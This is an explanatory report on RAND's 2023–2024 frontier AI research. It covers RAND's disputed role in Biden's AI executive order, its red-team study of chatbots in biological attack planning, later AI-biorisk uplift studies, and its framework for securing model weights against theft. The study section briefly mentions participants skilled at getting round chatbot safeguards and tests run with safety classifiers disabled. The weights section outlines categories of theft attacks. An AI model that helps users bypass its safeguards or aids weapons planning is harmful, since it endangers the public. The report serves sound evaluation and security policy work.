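# RAND's research on frontier AI in 2023 and 2024

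## RAND's AI policy centre and the October 2023 executive order

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that has advised the US government on security and domestic policy since the late 1940s. In 2023 and 2024 its researchers turned to the risks of the most capable AI models. They advised the White House on an executive order, tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks, wrote a report on protecting AI models from theft, and studied whether governments could regulate AI through the hardware it needs.

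A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's limits. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and researchers measure training compute by the total number of operations. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models that exist when its developer builds it.

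### People, centres and money

Jason Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. He came from the White House, where he had led policy on technology and national security, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) in the files of the House Science Committee. Earlier he had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, and had been founding director of a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Jeff Alstott, who joined RAND as a senior information scientist, had managed research programmes at the same intelligence agency and held technology posts at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council.

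At RAND, Alstott founded and directed the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which studied AI and other technologies with both civilian and dangerous uses. RAND's Meselson Center worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND announced in a newsletter that the two centers merged on 1 October 2025 into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

RAND's usual client is the government. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told the Senate that RAND manages three federally funded research centres for the Department of Defense and one for the Department of Homeland Security. Private donors also funded its AI work. Much of their money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November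 2025. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a first gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. A second gift, of $10.5 million, followed in October 2023, the month of the executive order. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), it supported the same two purposes, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies.

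Open Philanthropy lists further gifts of $2.5 million and $5 million from 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists another $2.5 million from May 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave TASP $6 million some time after July 2024. Together with the earlier gifts, these come to $32 million, excluding a separate $14 million for biosecurity.

Matheny could spend all of these gifts at his own discretion. The descriptions of the two 2023 gifts mention neither TASP nor the executive order, so they give no sign that the foundation paid for work on the order in particular. But discretionary money is hard for outsiders to trace, and a fund for research that "policymakers need" on emerging technology could easily have covered Alstott's work that year.

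### From testimony to the order

RAND's ideas first reached Washington through public testimony. Matheny offered eight recommendations to the Senate on 8 March 2023. One was to "consider" a regulatory framework for AI. Another was to treat high-performance computing hardware as critical infrastructure, and to consider rules for tracking where it goes and what its owners use it for. He testified again on 22 June, before the House Science Committee. Alstott later wrote in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that his own testimony built on that statement, Matheny (2023).

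On 19 September 2023, Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), carried RAND's standard disclaimer that the opinions were his alone. He argued that advanced AI could speed the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons, and that the government needed to see every stage of a model's development, from the chips to the release. His proposals were far more specific than Matheny's had been in March.

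He told the senators that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI. The Department of Transportation, for instance, could deal with self-driving cars. But no part of government had clear authority to act if someone was about to release an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He wanted Congress to give some agency that authority, including the power to refuse a release. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves rocket launches only if the rockets point away from people's houses.

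Less than six weeks later, on 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for the models that worried Alstott. The term means roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously harm security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The table compares his six recommendations with the order's provisions on AI security and gene synthesis.

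| Alstott's recommendation | What the order required | What it only asked companies to report, or encouraged | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report each cluster, its location and its computing power. The Commerce Department proposes rules on foreign customers of US cloud providers | Nothing further | A security standard for clusters; identity checks on US customers |
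| 2. Frontier developers keep responsible security procedures during and after training | No particular procedure | The physical and cyber protections around training and around the weights | Any minimum level of security |
| 3. Independent assessors examine frontier models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models wait | Federal guidance on red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws | The developer's test results and safety measures | The independent assessor; the power to hold a model back |
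| 4. A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | Nothing | Nothing | The safe harbour |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and devices identify their customers | Agencies make recipients of life-science funding buy from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework, which covers customers | Other suppliers may adopt the framework | A direct legal duty on suppliers; any mention of benchtop synthesizers |
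| 6. Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length | The same funding condition; federal screening standards and stress tests | Other suppliers may adopt the framework | Universal screening; the length threshold of 50 base pairs |

The order followed Alstott's first recommendation most closely, requiring cluster owners to report much as he had asked. He had also wanted customer checks on anyone running a very large computation, but the order's rules covered only foreign customers. This was probably because Biden issued that part of the order under emergency powers against malicious foreign cyber activity.

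The gap is wider on security and testing. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers describe how they protected their weights, but a company with weak protections could comply just by describing them. Companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, but until federal guidance existed, this covered only tests they had already chosen to run on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The order gave the government information about dangerous models but no new power to stop one, and that power was the point of Alstott's rocket comparison.

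The order used federal funding to encourage screening in gene synthesis. Laboratories with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened their orders and customers, though privately funded buyers could go elsewhere. Because federal money pays for a great deal of American life-science research, suppliers would have had a commercial reason to apply the screening framework to all their customers.

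The closest textual match between Alstott's testimony and the order is the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Alstott proposed it as the threshold for a duty to secure models, while the order used it for a duty to report on them. The order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which Alstott's testimony did not propose.

### The dispute over RAND's role

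In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order. Accounts differ mainly on how much RAND contributed. According to a later Senate letter, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. The letter also says that a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting shortly before Biden signed the order.

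Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat in *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that Politico had used "a conspiratorial tone" to describe ordinary think-tank work, and that RAND had supplied analysis to policymakers for decades. He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the executive order or aware of it. He pointed out that its provisions on protecting model weights followed voluntary commitments that the White House had already announced. Nearly two years later, in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it.

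These statements can all be true. A spokesperson could fairly call written drafts "recommendations", and Matheny could know about his staff's work without doing any of it. The statements don't show how much of RAND's wording remained in the final text.

On 13 September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in a letter to Matheny that RAND had had "an outsized role" in the order, and that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His evidence for the second claim was a footnote in which he invited the reader to compare the two documents.

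The order addressed the subjects of five recommendations but fully adopted none of them. Its provisions on frontier models contain no counterpart to the fourth, the safe harbour. Of the third recommendation, the order kept only a duty to report test results. It left out the outside assessor and the power to halt a release, the parts that would have constrained companies most. "Captures" is fair if it means that the order dealt with most of the same problems, but wrong as a description of what the order required.

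Overlap would be weak evidence of authorship in any case, because several of these ideas were already circulating. In his opening statement at the September hearing, before Alstott had spoken, Senator Mitt Romney mentioned proposals he had heard to test new models before release and to track powerful chips. Another witness, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also favoured screening DNA sequences. The shared figure of 10^26 is stronger evidence, since two drafters are unlikely to choose it independently, but it does not show who influenced whom. Alstott may have given the number to the White House, or he may have testified knowing what officials there already had in mind. RAND's own admission that it advised on the order is better evidence of its influence.

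Cruz asked for material that could have resolved this. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests, including a detailed account of RAND's role, a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023, and all documents it had given the government since January 2021. The deadline was 27 September 2024. RAND does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered in private.

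### The objection about ties

Behind the argument over drafting lay a broader suspicion about whose interests RAND was serving. Cruz's letter argued that the order protected established AI companies, and that RAND was close to those companies and to their funders. (The letter also accused RAND of helping the administration to censor social media, on the strength of its government-funded research into disinformation, which is a separate matter.)

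The most direct tie was to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Matheny was one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a growing share of the company's board and eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to a company statement quoted in the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Cruz was therefore wrong when he wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was still a member. But Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order, and by giving that reason for leaving, he acknowledged that the two roles could conflict.

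The letter also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is inaccurate because the foundation draws mainly on one couple's fortune. However, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he moved a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

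Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. According to Cruz, Matheny sat on the institute's board. Lazzaro (2023), summarising a Politico investigation for Fortune, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

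Critics of these organisations say they are connected by effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many of its members put great weight on preventing an AI catastrophe. Politico called both Matheny and Alstott well-known effective altruists. In 2017, Matheny told an effective altruism conference that even fairly junior government posts could carry "incredible influence", a remark that Fox News brought up again in 2025. Critics of the movement say its focus on catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

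Nevo replied that until recently effective altruists had been among the few people working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field would probably have met them. RAND's spokesperson told Fox News that RAND did not look at AI through the lens of "existential threat" and that Matheny valued a wide range of views.

Neither reply fully answers the objection, because people can share an outlook without taking orders, and the Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often back people who already agree with them. There is still a concern about whose views get a hearing when one foundation supports the research, the training programmes and some of the staff. The order's text gives mixed evidence on the charge that it favoured incumbents. Its compute threshold was several times higher than the amount used to train any existing model, so the first burdens would have fallen on the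 largest companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But rich companies can more easily afford reporting, and a fixed threshold would have reached smaller developers as computing costs fell.

### Revocation

In an April 2024 RAND paper, which Cruz's letter quotes, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Congress had passed no such legislation by the time Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that rescinding the order was one of the first things Trump did. The new administration argued that the order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

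By June 2026 the administration had changed course, which Scientific American (2026) called a major shift. The federal framework in late 2026 is based on an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Representative Don Beyer objected in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order* that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation. In 2023, Alstott had asked Congress to close this gap.

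## The red-team study of AI and biological attack planning, January 2024

In the Senate testimony that set out his six recommendations, on 19 September 2023, Alstott also said that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. His written testimony cites no study for this. RAND researchers were still questioning chatbots for a study of the subject three days after he spoke.

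In October 2023 the researchers published an interim report that described their method and some worrying answers from the models, but gave no results. RAND told its newsletter readers in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) that the models' output could help someone plan an attack. It was not yet known whether this output added anything to the harmful material already online. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the extra ability that an AI model gives a person beyond what the internet alone gives.

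Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. RAND credits it to its Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, though the report belonged to a research portfolio that Alstott oversaw as director of TASP. RAND paid for the work with its operating income and gifts from unnamed supporters.

### How the study worked

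Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios for the study, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Each scenario specified the attacker's aims, location, target population and resources. Teams of three researchers, called cells, played the attackers and had to write a plan for an attack.

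The core of the experiment consisted of twelve cells, three for each scenario. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one also had a chatbot called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The researchers assigned the cells at random. They did not name the two models because they did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products. Each cell was meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with LLM experience. The cells had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person, and could use only English-language online sources.

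Three extra cells, all with access to an LLM, worked on the third scenario. Two had members with operational experience who knew little about biology or LLMs. The third had highly experienced LLM users, and the researchers added it after seeing the original cells struggle to get useful help. In all, 45 people took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

Eight experts judged the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and a score of 7 or higher counted as satisfactory. Following the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert opinion, the experts first scored the plans independently. They then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, discussed them, and scored the plans again.

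The main measure was a viability score, the geometric mean of the two kinds of feasibility:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

One plan scored 3.75 for biology and 2.75 for operations, so its viability was √(3.75 × 2.75) = 3.21, slightly below the ordinary average of 3.25. The difference is larger when the two scores are further apart, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3 but a viability of only 2.2. The researchers wanted uneven scores to lower a plan's viability because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

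### What the scores showed

The table gives the viability scores of the 12 core cells.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Cells with an LLM averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 of cells without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if LLMs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%. Neither model on its own made a statistically significant difference. Compared with the internet-only cells, cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher (p = 0.87) and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). No plan in the study reached the satisfactory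 range.

Each scenario had only one internet-only cell, so a single unusual team could change the result. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it scored lowest of the four internet-only cells. Without that scenario, the LLM cells would trail the internet-only cells by about 0.56 points instead of 0.22. Participants' impressions were not a reliable guide to their scores either. The LLM B cell in the first scenario was pleased with the information it got from the model, but its plan scored lowest of the 12.

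The extra cell of experienced LLM users, who were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells. After reading the chat logs and talking to the members, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the cell did well mainly because its members read the academic literature carefully and understood it, and that they had not relied on the LLM for the central parts of their plan.

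The score is also not comparable with the others. The cell started and finished late, so only four experts judged its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion. Discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put this cell below the best core cell's score of 5.11.

The two inexperienced cells scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest scores in the study. Having an LLM did not make them competent planners. But the study had no inexperienced cell without an LLM for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models helped them. This gap is serious because much of the worry about AI and biological weapons is about people who lack expertise.

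### How much the result can support

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the LLMs available in summer 2023, but their statistics support only a weaker claim. They acknowledged that with 12 cells, the study could detect only differences of about 1 point or more. Even a true uplift of 1 point would have been statistically significant only about half the time, because chance would push the measured difference below the threshold as often as above it.

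The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to about 0.8 points better. So the study does not show that uplift was zero, but it is evidence against a very large effect. Adding 0.8 points to the internet-only average gives 4.3, a score that still indicates a plan with multiple flaws.

The report also understates how large a better study would have to be. It says that a sample ten times larger, or 120 cells, could detect a difference of 0.22 points. In a large sample, the t-value, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, has to reach 1.96. In this study it was 0.49 (ignoring the minus sign). If the spread of scores stays the same, t grows with the square root of the sample size, so a tenfold sample would bring it only to about 1.55. Reaching 1.96 requires a fourfold rise in t, which takes 16 times as many cells,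 or about 190.

The models' refusals also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B was more forthcoming, but users had to spend time checking its answers. The study therefore tested the models together with their safeguards, and it may have underestimated what the models could do without them. The researchers did not test models without safeguards or models retrained for the purpose. They noted that such models might be less capable, but that future versions could be both more capable and less restricted.

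The study covered only planning, not obtaining materials or doing laboratory work, which the researchers expected to be even harder. They noted that terrorists had used biological weapons in only 36 of 209,706 recorded attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. They printed this share as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.02%. If the task is that hard, one would expect weak plans from every cell, with or without an LLM.

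The report itself contains most of these cautions and states that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's publicity was less careful. In *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND told newsletter readers that existing LLMs "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a similar statement in RAND's publicity might be overstated, since the experiment had tested only planning. He also criticised the decision not to name the models, which prevents other researchers from repeating the test or comparing results.

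The study doesn't contradict Alstott if by "assisting" he meant producing relevant text, which the models did. But he then warned the senators that AI would lower the barriers to an attack, which requires help beyond what the internet already offers. RAND's experiment found no evidence that the models of that summer gave such help.

### The House letter

The interim report drew criticism from Congress before the final results appeared. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute under Biden's executive order and planned to fund outside research. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, the members complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been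 revised in response to expert criticism.

The letter's text did not name RAND, but a footnote listed RAND's biosecurity report as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review, according to the December 2023 news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. Two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told the reporter that RAND was among the groups NIST intended to fund. A committee spokesperson said that NIST had told staff on 2 November about planned grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. These accounts are evidence that NIST planned to fund RAND, but they do not show that it awarded a grant. In an updated version of the article (2023), a RAND spokeswoman accused the committee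 of misrepresentation.

In the final report, Mouton and colleagues thanked three peer reviewers, and also thanked the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman for a detailed review. One of the peer reviewers worked at RAND, and another, like Hoffman, held an adjunct post there. The third was James Michael Gilmore, a former director of operational testing at the Department of Defense. This was a real review, but RAND both ran it and published the report, so it differed from review by an independent journal.

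Mouton and colleagues also quoted the committee's call for quantitative metrics and test methods as a reason for their research, although their exercise had been running since at least August. The comparison with an internet-only group addressed part of the complaint, because much of the earlier evidence consisted of alarming chatbot answers with nothing to compare them to.

### Evidence since 2024

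Within days of RAND's final report, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which describes a larger experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

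OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and neither difference was statistically significant. Walsh reported that critics disputed this, because the result would have been significant without a correction OpenAI applied. The two studies used different tasks and scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, a study that needed a difference of about 1 point could easily have missed an effect of the size OpenAI measured in biologists. The studies were also not fully independent, since Gryphon Scientific designed and graded OpenAI's tasks.

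The federal National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology likewise concluded that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing information sources as of late 2024, according to the survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also cites RAND's work. But by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described substantial advances since May 2024 on tests of biological weapons expertise, and warned that large-scale risks from near-future models were increasingly hard to rule out.

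Writing for RAND in June 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) disputed the assumption that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by hand and cannot easily put into words. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they cited a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged the guidance accurate. In the final version, which RAND published that December, they concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

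Brent and McKelvey's paper conflicts with the tone of the 2024 report more than with its data. They examined newer models and assessed whether the models' instructions were correct, rather than whether people did better with them than with the internet. Correct instructions are necessary for uplift but do not establish it. It is also doubtful that evidence from making explosives applies to laboratory work with viruses. RAND published their paper in a series for perspectives on policy issues and the 2024 study as a research report.

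The best test of the tacit knowledge argument so far is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading LLMs with their safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught them the techniques. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

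The LLM group did get further. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, it had more people succeed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial, like RAND's, does not rule out a modest effect. Its low completion rates suggest that written guidance is not enough for most beginners, contrary to Brent and McKelvey. But nine novices finished without a teacher, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge does not stop everyone.

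Whether the LLM group's faster progress counts as uplift depends partly on the definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a 2025 RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute focuses on help for bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks. Progress through the intermediate steps meets RAND's definition, but less clearly meets the institute's.

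Human trials are slow and expensive, and the models in them are out of date by the time the results appear, so RAND has moved towards testing models directly. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025) used an automated grader to score 11 LLMs on instructions for common laboratory procedures. The grader matched human experts in preliminary checks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026) tested seven LLM agents, which can operate software as well as answer questions. The agents could choose specialised biological tools and begin to use them, which could lower the expertise a user needs. Ella Guest, who wrote the 2024 study with two colleagues, also worked on this one. The 2024 study tested chatbots as assistants to a human planner, whereas an agent can do some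 of the technical work itself.

By 2025 Anthropic was treating the risk more seriously than RAND's 2024 result would suggest. When it released Claude Opus 4 that year, it applied stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had this ability, though it had not shown that it did. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published tests of eight developers and found no strong evidence that LLMs let amateurs build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests were too limited to rule out that possibility. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic had also funded longer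 studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect the risk.

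## The report on securing AI model weights, May 2024

Biden's executive order set no minimum level of security for model weights, and AI companies' safety policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Seven months after the order, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposed five levels of protection, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last.

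Nevo's Meselson Center produced the report. Alstott was one of its six authors, as was Dan Lahav, who worked at Pattern Labs, a security company. RAND paid for the work with gifts from supporters it did not name.

### Why weights

The weights of a frontier model are the product of a great deal of compute, data and technical skill. Nevo and colleagues cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs.

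The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights. Running the model also takes some compute, which Nevo and colleagues estimate costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. They converted the figure to about $0.0065 per word, but it comes to about $0.0067 per thousand words, so misusing a stolen model would cost about a thousandth of what their per-word figure implies.

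Weights are also easier to guard than training data or architecture. Developers often collect their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so other people can get it too. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many employees need to know it. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most employees also don't need to read the weights directly to do their work. The main difficulty is that companies sell access to their models over the internet, so they cannot keep the weights offline.

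### Interviews, literature and workshops

RAND published an interim report in 2023, with Alstott and Matheny among its authors. They had found about 40 ways to steal weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and the final list in the May 2024 report has 38.

For the final report, the authors interviewed 32 experts (their conclusion says 31):

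- eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies
- six other senior staff at those companies
- six government national security staff who specialised in information security
- six prominent security experts from industry
- four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations
- two specialists in insider threats

More than half of the experts interviewed for the report worked, or had worked, at the organisations that would have to carry out its recommendations. They knew the existing defences well, but many had employers who would have to pay for stronger ones.

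The researchers searched academic papers, security reports, government documents and news coverage for real cases of each attack. They kept an attack on the list if they found such a case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret. The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was, commented on draft scores and discussed them at in-person workshops.

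### From attackers to security levels

The authors sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Attacks that first become feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | 10 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 5 |
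| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | 14 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | 8 |
| OC5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | 1 |

An insider in OC3 has much less money and expertise than a syndicate, but already has access to the company's systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates that the most capable states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

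The 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising login credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. For each vector, the experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed, from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further attacks.

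*Securing AI Model Weights* treats an attack as feasible for a class if its rating for that class is above 1, and this determines the security level at which defences start. Bribery, which belongs to the human intelligence category, is rated 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. It first becomes feasible at OC3, so defences against it belong in security level 3 (SL3) and every level above. An armed break-in is rated 1 for the first three classes and 2 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4.

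The last column of the table applies the same rule to all 38 vectors. This also resolves an inconsistency in the report. The number of attacks feasible only for states is "about a dozen" in the summary but eight in the main text. Based on the ratings, there are nine: eight begin at OC4, and one, a military takeover of the site, begins at OC5.

Only one attack begins at OC5, so the rule cannot explain why SL5 requires so much more than SL4. RAND's researchers also consulted experts on how defences interact and how much redundancy a system needs, and those judgements probably account for most of the difference between the top two levels.

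### What the higher levels demand

SL1 is roughly the security a company gets by using modern commercial products and cloud providers. SL2 adds established good practice across the whole organisation. RAND's (2024) benchmarks for the three higher levels require much more, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Dedicated devices under central control | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |
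| Access to weights | Only through software that makes copying harder | Specialised hardware for every external interface | Supervision for everyone |
| People | A programme against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Security that matches the company's own | Audited hardware and a strict list of permitted software | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
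| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The number of layers doubles at each step, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation. Other requirements come from federal standards. SL4, for example, includes the government's strictest security standard for commercial cloud services, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to what Top Secret intelligence receives.

Nevo and colleagues called eight measures urgent. They said developers should write a security plan focused on theft of the weights, keep copies on a few monitored systems, and cut the number of people with access. Developers should also make it harder to copy weights through the software that uses them, set up programmes against insider threats, add layers of defence, and hire outside teams to simulate realistic attacks. The eighth measure was confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is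 using it. Nevo and colleagues thought most of these measures were feasible within about a year, though confidential computing would be harder.

*Securing AI Model Weights* judged SL5 impossible in 2024 because existing products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies would need new hardware that could run a model without exposing its weights. The report estimated that the strongest protections might take five years to develop and deploy, and it advised companies to start soon.

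The report also said that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. It did not argue this at length, but its findings suggest two reasons. First, governments have most of the experience of protecting Top Secret material. Second, a company cannot easily prepare for methods that only intelligence agencies know about, and many of the national security experts interviewed for the report said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

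### How far to trust the framework

The ratings are rounded summaries of experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Some gave ranges or written comments instead of numbers, so the authors described each score as a "center of mass" rather than an average. They disregarded an expert's view if real attacks directly contradicted it.

The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and conventional digital attacks, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical, supply chain and human methods. They also broadly agreed on the defences at SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. The framework's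 estimates are therefore least certain for state attackers, the group that matters most for national security.

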